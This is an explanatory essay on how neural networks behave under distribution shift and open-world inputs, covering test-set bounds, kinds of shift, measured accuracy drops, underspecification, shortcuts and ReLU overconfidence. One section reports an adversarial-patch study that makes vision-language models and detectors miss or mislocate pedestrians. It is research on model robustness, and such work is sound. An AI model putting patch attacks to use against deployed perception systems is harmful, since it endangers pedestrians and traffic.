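# Neural networks in open-world, non-IID use, and the case for knowing their behaviour over all inputs

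## What does it mean to deploy a network in an open world?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on a collection of examples until the network's outputs fit them well. The developers then usually judge the network on test data, which are examples from the same collection that they held back from training. A bank, a carmaker or a website then puts the network to use. In an open-world setting, nobody knows beforehand which inputs the network will receive, and some may be of a kind that the training data never contained. People disagree about how useful the test score still is in such a setting, and about whether somebody must find out what the network does on every input it can accept, including unexpected ones.

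### A function on a very large set

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. The network is then a mathematical function *f* that assigns one output to each member of a set X, the input space. This is true even of a chatbot that may give different replies to the same question. Its network computes the same next-word probabilities whenever it is given the same text, and a separate random draw picks the word.

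A small example makes the size of X concrete. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, trained two networks to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones, with images from MNIST, a standard collection of scanned digits. Each image has 28 rows of 28 pixels, 784 in all, and each pixel holds one of 256 grey levels. The network turns the image into a single number, the logit, where a high value stands for one digit and a low value for the other. Any combination of grey levels is a valid input, so the number of inputs is

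$$256^{784} = 10^{784 \times \log_{10} 256} \approx 10^{1888}.$$

Liu and colleagues also built a toy case with images of 5 by 5 pixels, each pixel either black or white. There are 2^25 such images, about 33.5 million, and a computer checking a billion images a second would get through them in a thirtieth of a second. The same computer would need about 10^1879 seconds for the 28 by 28 MNIST images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, is much larger than an MNIST image and has roughly 10^362,500 possible values. A text of 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,700.

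Nearly all of the 10^1888 grey images look like the static on an old television, and the function *f* is defined on them too. The classifier returns a logit for static, or for a photograph of a shoe shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels, just as it does for a neatly written zero. It has no output that means "neither" unless its developers add one.

### What a test set can establish

The training distribution, P, describes how often each pair of an input *x* and a correct answer *y* occurs in the developers' training and test data. The deployment distribution, Q, describes the same for the data the network receives in use. Examples are independent and identically distributed (IID) if they all come from the same distribution and none affects any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the standard account of machine learning as a contract under which training and test examples share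 one distribution, and adds that deployment often breaks this contract.

To measure performance one needs a loss, a number that records how bad an output is. The risk of a network under a distribution is its expected loss there:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk $R_P(f)$ is the probability of an error. We cannot compute it directly because P is unknown. In-distribution accuracy, the share of correct answers on held-out data from P, estimates $1 - R_P(f)$.

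Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts a limit on how far off this estimate can be. For a network fixed in advance and N independent test items from P,

$$\Pr\big(\,|\text{test error} - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\,\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

If the right-hand side is 0.05 and N is 10,000, the size of the full MNIST test set, then ε is $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000}$, or about 0.0136. A network that gets 2% of the test items wrong therefore has, at 95% confidence, a true error rate between 0.6% and 3.4%. Halving the margin requires four times as many items.

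The inequality does not depend on the size of X or the number of weights. Ten thousand images are about one part in 10^1884 of the input space, yet they are enough to estimate the error rate to within 1.4 percentage points. This is possible because the inequality concerns an average under P, and P gives almost all its probability to a tiny part of X. (The part to which a distribution gives any probability is its support.) If P produces some input once in a billion draws, that input will almost certainly be missing from the test set. The bound holds whatever the network does with it, because one error in a billion hardly changes the average.

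The guarantee has conditions, and developers can break some of them before deployment. One condition is that they choose the network before looking at the test data. If they try 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 items and keep the best, the bound has to hold for all 1,000 at once. Zhao gives the standard correction, which adds up the chances of a misleading result over all the candidates. Here, it widens the margin from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

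The remaining conditions concern the outside world. The bound is about P, so it applies in deployment only if Q equals P. If they differ, retesting may be enough. For example, a hospital that can collect 10,000 labelled cases from its own patients can run the test again, and the same margin then holds for Q. The problem is harder when no such sample can be collected because Q is unknown, keeps changing, or depends on the network itself.

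### Inputs from a different distribution

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines distribution shift as a failure of the IID assumption in which training and test data have different distributions. This definition covers only the "identically distributed" part of IID. The joint probability of an input x and its label y can be written as P(x)P(y | x) or P(y)P(x | y), and researchers classify and name the common shifts by which of these factors changes.

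| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | A camera system trained on daytime pictures runs at night |
| Label shift | P(y), the mix of answers | P(x given y) | Flu becomes common in winter, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the right answer for an input | Nothing need stay the same | A question about income tax gets a new right answer when the law changes |
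| New classes | The set of possible answers | The old classes may look as they did | A sign reader built for Europe meets a Chinese traffic sign |

The examples of the night-time camera and the Chinese sign come from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025). The review also lists more mundane causes of shift, such as a blurred lens, a loosened mounting, and a software module that reports the temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. It also names sampling bias, which arises because some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to record. The training data may therefore misrepresent the world even before the world changes.

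Label shift can look harmless, since every class keeps its appearance. A calculation with invented figures shows otherwise. Say that 80% of people with flu have a certain cough, and 20% of people without it. When 5% of patients have flu, a patient with the cough has flu with probability 0.04/0.23, about 17%. When 30% have it, the probability is 0.24/0.38, about 63%. The cough is the same and the disease is the same, yet a network that learned its probabilities in summer is badly wrong in January. (So label shift usually changes P(y given x) as well. What sets it apart from concept shift in general is that P(x given y) holds still, which gives an analyst something to correct with.)

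These names depend on an assumption about what has stayed the same, and that assumption can be false. According to Zhao, the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking the assumption. A night-time picture of a road is a case of pure covariate shift only if the same picture would still get the same label.

Researchers use the terms for distribution shift inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with an added class, but the term usually means that the classes stay the same and their frequencies change. "Semantic shift" is used even less consistently. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) use it for changes in what the categories are, such as when inputs belong to categories absent from the training data. In Zhao's table it means nearly the opposite, that the underlying task stays the same and some incidental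 mechanism changes.

### Inputs that depend on one another

Inputs may not be independent even when their mix looks right. When a car's camera records thirty frames a second, a lorry that confuses the network in one frame will most likely confuse it in the next. If 10,000 test frames come in 100 bunches of 100, and the network gets each bunch either wholly right or wholly wrong, the developers in effect have 100 independent items. Hoeffding's margin then grows from 1.4 points to 13.6. The order of inputs can also matter. Hodge and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and reward, it may take a whole sequence of inputs to determine what state the system is in, so whether a situation is familiar can depend on how the system got there.

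Dependence also arises when a network's predictions change the data it later receives. If a navigation app predicts the fastest route out of a concert, many drivers may take it, and the resulting jam makes the prediction false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys the research on such cases. The field replaces the fixed deployment distribution with a map D from the network's weights θ to the distribution that results from using the network with those weights. Here Q is D(θ), and the quantity of interest is the network's risk on that distribution. A test set collected before deployment cannot sample it, because the distribution does not yet exist.

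The obvious remedy is to retrain on the new data, but the new network then shifts the data again. If this process settles, the resulting network is the best choice for the distribution it produces, which researchers call performatively stable. It may differ from the performatively optimal network, which has the lowest risk when each candidate is evaluated on the distribution it would produce. Stability is much easier to check because it requires data from only one deployment, while proving optimality requires considering how every other possible network would have changed the distribution. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes that the standard guarantees that retraining settles apply only if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the weights, relative to how sharply the loss curves.

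Feedback can also spoil the records a developer would use for a fresh test set. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of lending. Once a network decides who gets a loan, the bank's later data contain only the loans it approved, so the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have paid. The network's error rate on recent customers may look excellent, but no test on those records, however large, will uncover the mistaken refusals. The paper also warns that such effects may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time.

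In the lending case, people may also adapt on purpose. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe applicants who change their payment patterns once they know that a network scores them, which breaks the correlations the network learned from earlier customers. Most of these applicants mean no harm, but a spam filter faces the same kind of adaptation from senders who do. A sender tries different wordings, sees which messages get through, and sends more of those, so each new message depends on the filter's earlier outputs, especially its errors. There is no fixed Q for a test set to imitate, because a better filter would lead the same sender to write different messages.

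### What people mean by "open world"

Under the closed-world assumption, as Hodge and colleagues state it, training, test and run-time data are drawn IID from one distribution. Researchers call use without that assumption "open world", but different groups mean different departures from it.

In computer vision, "open world" often refers to open-set recognition, a term Wang and colleagues trace to a 2012 paper by Scheirer and co-authors. The task is to sort inputs into the known classes and identify those that belong to none of them. A related task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, tries to spot inputs that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. The two overlap so much that methods built for one can be used for the other. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, distinguish them by noting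 that open-set recognition assigns inputs from outside the known classes to an extra "unknown" class, which OOD detection does not have.

Other researchers, including those who work on learning with unseen classes, want the network to do something useful with unfamiliar material, so merely flagging every unfamiliar image would not be enough. Liu and colleagues cite two 2022 papers, *Open-world semi-supervised learning* by Cao, Brbić and Leskovec and one by Sun and Li, as cases where researchers expect a model to apply what it has learned to OOD data. ("Semi-supervised" means that only some of the training examples have labels.)

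In the broadest sense, open-world systems are those with little or no control over their inputs. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) describes them as systems whose inputs come from the same input space as the training data but possibly from completely different distributions. Examples include a chatbot that accepts any text and a public service that screens uploaded pictures, which takes any file in the right format, whether or not it resembles anything the developers had in mind.

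Openness in this sense comes in degrees. Engineers of self-driving vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions (such as rain, wind and road type) to which their safety claims are limited. There can still be gaps within this domain, such as a rare sign that appears in too few training pictures for the network to learn it. Hodge and colleagues observe that at the highest level of driving automation, the domain is the whole real world. Zhao expresses the same idea in terms of risk. The analyst considers the worst risk over a family of distributions that the network might meet, for instance from other hospitals, later years or new groups of users, and this family is larger when the setting is more open.

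"Non-IID" has a special meaning in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared network without sharing their data. It means that the clients' data differ from one another. For example, one phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and another mostly receipts. These differences can make training harder even if the finished network never meets an unfamiliar input. Zhao and colleagues use "non-IID learning" more broadly, for any learning from data that do not all come IID from one distribution, and count OOD detection as a special case.

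### Where the claim about all inputs comes from

In the introduction to their paper, Liu and colleagues define open-world settings as those in which the test distribution differs from the training distribution. They write that networks increasingly serve "open-world, non-IID applications", and they therefore think it crucial to know a network's complete output distribution, which counts every input the network can accept. They note that researchers usually evaluate networks on chosen subsets of the input space X: ordinary test sets, sets of OOD inputs, and adversarial sets, whose inputs have been altered to cause an error. The full input space contains all of these subsets, along with all the images that no human would recognise.

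The output distribution they have in mind is a histogram. For each value *z* that the logit can take, it records how many inputs in X the network maps to *z*. Divided by the size of X, this becomes

$$p(z) = \frac{\text{number of } x \in X \text{ with } f(x) = z}{|X|},$$

which is the probability of the output *z* when every possible image is equally likely. The uniform distribution in this formula is a reference distribution, one that an analyst chooses in order to count or weigh inputs, and it makes no claim about which images will turn up in practice. Since no one can list 10^1888 images, the paper proposes a sampling method that estimates the histogram.

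A broader version of the claim would call for any kind of knowledge that covers every input. Examples include a count of the outputs, a proof that no input leads to a certain output, and the probability of failure under a reference distribution that includes every input.

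## How much does test accuracy say once the inputs change?

Suppose that 99% of the inputs in P are common cases and 1% are rare ones, and that a network errs on 0.5% of the common cases and 60% of the rare ones. Its error rate under P is

$$0.99 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.60 = 0.01095,$$

so it scores 98.9%. Now let rare cases make up 40% of what the network receives in use. The error rate becomes

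$$0.60 \times 0.005 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.243,$$

and the accuracy is 75.7%. The network is the same as before, and so is the right answer to every input. The new mix does not even contain a kind of case that P lacked. The test score was a correct average for one mix, in which a 60% error rate on rare cases cost only 0.6 of a percentage point.

A developer who had thought of marking the rare cases could have found the problem beforehand. A test set of 10,000 items contains about 100 of them, and the network gets about 60 of those wrong. With a separate error rate for each kind of case, the developer can calculate the accuracy for any mix of the two. The method fails if nobody knows which cases to mark, or if the network is used on kinds of cases that are missing from the test set.

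The same arithmetic makes it hard to compare systems already in use. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that California collects on self-driving tests, which record how often the automated driving disengaged. Companies choose their own vehicles, routes and environments, so a low disengagement rate may come from a good system or from easy roads. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the conditions under which performance was measured as part of any claim about it.

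### Drops that researchers have measured

Accuracy can fall by several percentage points even when the inputs change very little. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled pictures, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and paid workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check them under the original instructions. They then tested classifiers from about a decade of research on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

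With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance accounts for at most about one point of the eleven-point drop in accuracy. Ten years of tuning models on the same test sets doesn't seem to explain the drop, since the later models, which had gone through the most tuning, tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, so each point gained on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drops to a small difference in how hard the pictures are. They could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, so a data-cleaning choice that few ImageNet users would have noticed apparently accounted for the eleven points.

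Larger and more natural changes are the subject of Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets from applications such as medicine and wildlife monitoring. Seven of the ten report accuracy in some form, and the table shows five of those:

| Task | What differs in the shifted test | Comparison accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides | A hospital absent from training | 93.2% | 70.3% |
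| Classify land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Identify a genetic change from cell images | New laboratory batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Flag toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Complete computer code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

A network may do worse on Q than on P because Q is harder, in which case even a network trained on Q would do badly there. To control for this in the satellite and cell-image tasks, Koh and colleagues trained a second network on a mixture that included data from Q and tested both networks on Q. The gaps of 16.3 and 9.9 points therefore measure the effect of the shift rather than the difficulty of the pictures. For tumours and code they had to compare with held-out data from P, which is a weaker control. The comments row is a real case of the pattern in the worked example, with a single network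 that averages 92.2% over all comments but is right 56.0% of the time on one group.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that other researchers had designed for such shifts, but on most of the datasets these did no better than ordinary training. The exception was the comments task, where a method that concentrates on the worst group during training raised the 56.0% to 70.0%.

WILDS was built from datasets where shifts caused large drops in performance, so it cannot be used to estimate how often shifts cause drops. It left out other real shifts that were tested and where performance held up, such as recognizing objects in driving footage from different places and rating Yelp reviews by different users. It is hard to know in advance which shifts will do little harm.

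### Newer models, and a change in the kind of failure

The networks in those studies are old by now. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) tested six object detectors and five recent vision-language models, which take a picture and a written request and answer in text. The vision-language models were small, of the size that might run inside a vehicle or robot. Each model had to draw a box around the one person in a picture. On photographs from three public collections, each model located between 83.0% and 100% of the people. Every model did worse on 999 street scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Qwen3-VL-2B still found 90.3% of the people, while InternVL3-2B, which had found over 90% in each of the three collections, found 27.6%.

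No model in the comparison was trained on Waymo scenes, so these figures lack the control that Koh and colleagues used. Pedestrians seen from a moving car are harder to locate, and part of the drop may come from that difficulty rather than from the change in inputs.

Liang and colleagues mainly set out to attack the models. For each one, they optimised a patterned patch that makes the model miss a person wearing it. They trained the patches on the photographs and tested them on both kinds of scene, counting only people whom the model could still locate when a plain grey square replaced the patch. A model that misses the person may return no box, or a box in the wrong place, such as on the patch. A planning program can at least detect that a box is missing, whereas a misplaced box looks the same to it as a correct one.

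| Model | Photographs: no box | Photographs: wrong box | Waymo: no box | Waymo: wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% | 39.7% |
| GDINO-Tiny (detector that takes text) | 49.4% | 14.2% | 8.8% | 53.3% |
| YOLO11s (conventional detector) | 72.8% | 5.5% | 81.5% | 4.6% |

InternVL3-2B looks safer in the street if judged by the overall rate, since the patch defeats it on 35.4% of the counted Waymo scenes, down from 57.7% of the photographs. But misplaced boxes, the failures that other software is least able to catch, rose from 1% to nearly 31%. A safeguard built around missing boxes would have been useful on the photographs but nearly useless in traffic. The conventional detectors' mix of failures changed much less. Liang and colleagues pasted the patches into the pictures digitally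 and had full access to each model, so the rates may differ for a printed patch and a less informed attacker. The InternVL3-2B figures for Waymo also come from only about 300 scenes.

In robotics, a network's error can also change its next input. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran five simulated tasks 20 times each, then repeated the runs from the same starting positions with a black rectangle over part of the camera image. Successes fell from 57 in 100 to 17. The simulated objects and physics were the same in both conditions, but a movement based on a partly hidden view leads to a different next view, so the runs diverge.

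A drop of 40 points is far beyond chance for 100 runs, though all the runs used one random seed. Oddly, when Mahato and Ren altered the colours instead, the robot never failed in 100 runs, although it had failed 43 times with unaltered images. The exact size of the effect is uncertain until somebody repeats the experiment with other seeds.

### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues had noticed that the ranking of models hardly changed on their new test sets. The best classifiers on the old pictures were, with few exceptions, the best on the new ones. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, including modern networks and much older methods such as nearest neighbours, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from P and on data from a shifted distribution Q. Across many pairs of P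 and Q, the two accuracies lie close to a line of the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + b.$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell-curve) distribution. Its inverse maps accuracies between 0% and 100% onto the whole number line, sending 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, where they bunch up and each further point is harder to gain. On an invented line with *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.5, a model with 95% accuracy under P has 87% under Q, and one with 98% has 94%, so a three-point gain on the test set comes with a gain of almost seven points in use.

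The line fits the real data closely. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models on a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet pictures, and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite task from WILDS. When Miller and colleagues varied the size of the models, the length of training and the amount of training data, the models moved along the CIFAR-10 line and hardly ever off it.

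This is strong evidence that the test score is useful after a shift. If such a line holds, a buyer choosing between two networks should take the one with the higher test accuracy, even if both will lose ten points in use. But the size of the drop depends on *a* and *b*, and fitting them requires labelling data from Q and running several models on it.

Similarly, language models that score better in their training domain usually do better outside it too. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) starts from this earlier finding and tests whether a model that does well on one shifted dataset will also do well on another. The analysis first removes the effect of in-domain performance statistically, because otherwise it would mostly measure that.

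Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which one can derive it. Say there are two equally common classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each input is a list of *d* numbers scattered around *yμ* with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy under P is Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now shift the data by replacing μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. The same calculation gives

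$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta .$$

Without the last term, this is an exact line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The last term contains θ·Δ, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the direction of the shift. Two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles, and the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.003 when *d* is 100,000. So all classifiers trained without knowledge of Δ fall close to the same line.

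The derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to the network. Someone who knows θ can choose Δ to point in the opposite direction, which makes the cosine −1. The last term can then be large and differ between classifiers. A new camera or a new year probably doesn't produce inputs that target one network's weaknesses, but a spammer does.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Among networks with 95% accuracy on tumour slides from the training hospitals, accuracy on slides from an unseen hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. For photographs from wildlife cameras at new sites, R² was 0.88 among networks pretrained on ImageNet, but only 0.54 among those trained from scratch.

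The correlation was also weak for CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added. In the simple model above, the data scatter equally in all directions, but neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be alike, so noise that is independent from pixel to pixel changes the shape of the scatter. The theory then no longer predicts a line. To test this explanation, Miller and colleagues made noise whose pixels vary together in the same way as those of real pictures, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. So the theory explains something about real images, though Miller and colleagues do not claim that it can predict which natural shifts will produce a line.

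Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later reported an inverse relation in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On several real datasets, models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy, meaning accuracy under P, did worse under Q. They also point out that researchers could easily miss this, because many studies train a large number of models and keep those with the best ID accuracy. If the relation is inverse, this discards the models that would have done best under the shift, and the remaining models may not show the inverse relation.

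According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), noisy data can cause such a reversal. A network that fits wrong training labels has to distinguish those examples from their correctly labelled neighbours. It can do so when the inputs contain many nuisance features, which are details with no bearing on the answer. This may do little harm while those features keep their usual values, but when a shift changes them, the network's answers change too. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error under Q that depends on the noise and the nuisance features.

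The line therefore holds for many shifts, often very precisely, but fails for some that matter, including a change of hospital, so I would not call it a law. Confirming that it holds for a new Q requires labelled examples from Q.

### Equal test scores, different networks

Two networks can have the same test score and behave very differently after a shift. Suppose a second network errs on 1% of the common cases in the opening example and 10% of the rare ones. Its accuracy under P is also 98.9%, but with 40% rare cases it scores 95.4%, almost twenty points more than the first. A developer who looks only at held-out accuracy has no reason to prefer either network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many networks that differ in this way but are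 about equally good on held-out data.

Researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting weights. Average test accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points between runs. On heavily pixelated copies of the test pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The small differences in test accuracy were a poor guide to which runs would be most accurate on the pixelated pictures.

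The scatter among the 50 runs is compatible with a tight line. Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, so a few points of scatter are barely visible. The 50 runs are all at nearly the same place on the line, so the only visible differences between them are scatter.

The seed can also have little effect on average accuracy. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the 50 runs averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 of a point. But any two of them gave different answers on 51% of those pictures, compared with about 25% on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The seed therefore had a large effect on a network's answers to individual pictures, which matter more to a patient or a pedestrian than its average accuracy.

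One cause of such differences is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from P but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training data, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

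At least three rules fit the original data, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). They give the same answers on every input P can produce, so no test set from P, however large, can distinguish them. A person would choose the shape, but nothing in the training data marks it as the intended rule. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture.

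Shortcuts also occur in serious applications. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations that call for different remedies. In the stars-and-moons case, a network that used shape would score just as well on the test data, so the developer could have had a better network without losing test accuracy. In other cases, using the shortcut improves accuracy under P. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a network that uses the marks will score higher than one that ignores them, as long as the marks are there. A developer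 who aims for the highest test accuracy then encourages the network to use the marks. The inverse relation that Teney and colleagues observed could arise in this way.

Researchers still look for shortcuts in current models. *Seeing without Looking* is a 2026 study of vision-language benchmarks.

*Seeing without Looking* randomly deleted a large part of the image data before models answered questions from POPE, a benchmark that checks whether they report objects that are not in a picture. Overall accuracy often hardly fell. The models may be taking a shortcut by guessing from regularities in the questions, but the pictures may also repeat the same information, or the questions may need only a rough impression. The study concludes that the models do use the image, but that benchmark accuracy often overstates how closely they examine it. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language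 models under 133 kinds and strengths of image corruption, includes a run with no image as a similar check.

### A bound, and the term that needs labels

Can a developer put a limit on the error under Q before anyone has labelled data from Q? Shai Ben-David and co-authors derived a classic bound on it, which Miller and colleagues cite as the first of its type. Consider yes-or-no classifiers from some class H, for instance all networks of one architecture, and let R again be the error probability. Then for every *f* in H,

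$$R_Q(f) \;\le\; R_P(f) \;+\; \sup_{g,h \in H}\big|\Pr_Q(g \ne h) - \Pr_P(g \ne h)\big| \;+\; \lambda,$$

$$\lambda = \min_{g \in H}\,[R_P(g) + R_Q(g)].$$

A test set from P estimates the first term, R_P(*f*).

The middle term compares P and Q by how often classifiers in H disagree with each other on inputs from each. Any two classifiers *g* and *h* in H may disagree more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other, and the term is the largest such difference over all pairs. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so unlabelled inputs from P and Q are enough in principle to estimate the term, though finding the worst pair is hard in practice when H is a large class of networks.

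The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in H can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well on both distributions.

To prove the bound, let *g* be the classifier that attains λ. Whenever *f* is wrong on an input from Q, either *g* is wrong too or *f* and *g* disagree, so R_Q(*f*) is at most R_Q(*g*) plus the rate of disagreement under Q. That rate exceeds the rate under P by at most the middle term. Under P, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most R_P(*f*) + R_P(*g*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

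In the opening example R_P(*f*) is 0.011. If H is rich enough to contain two classifiers that agree on every common case and disagree on every rare one, the middle term is 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39. If H also contains a classifier that makes no errors, λ is zero. The bound on the error rate is then 0.401, which is correct but loose, since the true rate is 0.243. Miller and colleagues similarly object that such bounds allow a wide band of accuracies around the test score, whereas real models often lie on a thin line inside that band.

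Nobody can estimate the term λ without labelled data from Q, because it contains R_Q(*g*). Suppose Q has exactly the same inputs as P, with every right answer reversed. The middle term is then zero, but λ is 1, and a network with no errors under P is wrong on every input under Q. No number of unlabelled inputs from Q would reveal the change. Most real shifts are far milder, but a developer who assumes that λ is small is relying on knowledge of the subject, not on a measurement.

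Several methods nevertheless try to estimate accuracy under Q from unlabelled inputs. One runs several models on the same inputs and uses their rate of agreement as a sign of accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that the order of the agreement scores closely matched the order of the true accuracies on two shifted datasets, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). This helps with choosing between models, but agreement is less useful for detecting errors that the models share, because networks that have all learned the same shortcut will agree on wrong answers.

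*ALSA* (2025) presents a method that estimates the accuracy itself from the network's logits. Its average error stayed below ten percentage points on every dataset tested, while each rival method exceeded that on at least one. *ALSA* adds that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions. With the reversed answers, any such method would receive the same inputs and logits whether the true accuracy was 100% or zero.

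## What do networks do on inputs unlike their training data?

Training loss and test score both depend only on inputs that P can produce. As in the stars-and-moons case, two networks can agree on all of those inputs and still differ on others. A network's output on television static therefore depends on its architecture (which operations it performs, and in what order), its initial random weights, and the training procedure. The training data still have some influence, because the static passes through weights fitted to digits, but training never corrected the network's output on static.

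Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a pair of networks that come close to this. One learned to classify CIFAR-10 pictures in the usual way. For the other, half of every training batch was noise, and the loss on the noise was lowest when the network gave all ten classes the same probability. Each network got 8.87% of the test pictures wrong. On new noise images, the ordinary network gave its top class a probability of 82.5% on average, while the other gave 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. (The probability of the top class is known as the network's confidence.)

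### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues also proved that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer if the input is far enough away, in nearly every direction. A classifier turns its logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities with the softmax formula,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}},$$

which depends only on the differences between logits. If those differences keep growing, the confidence tends to 1.

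The theorem concerns ReLU networks. Each layer of such a network computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and replaces every negative result with zero. (This replacement is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit.) For a given input, each unit is either on, and passes its value along, or off. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network amounts to one weighted sum per class:

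$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + c_k.$$

A finite number of units has a finite number of patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each with its own $v_k$ and $c_k$. The regions have flat sides and are convex, so a straight line that leaves a region cannot re-enter it.

Now multiply every value in an input *x* by a number *a*, and let *a* grow. The point *ax* moves outwards along a straight ray. It can enter each region only once, and there are finitely many regions, so from some point on it stays in the same one. There the logit of class *k* is $a\,(v_k \cdot x) + c_k$, which changes in proportion to *a*. If *k* is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its confidence is

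$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \ne k} e^{-a (v_k - v_r)\cdot x \,+\, c_r - c_k}},$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as *a* grows.

With two classes and logits of 2*a* and *a*, the formula gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which is 73% at *a* = 1 and 99.995% at *a* = 10. The confidence rises because the logits are ten times as far apart, even though the larger input may look no more like a member of the winning class.

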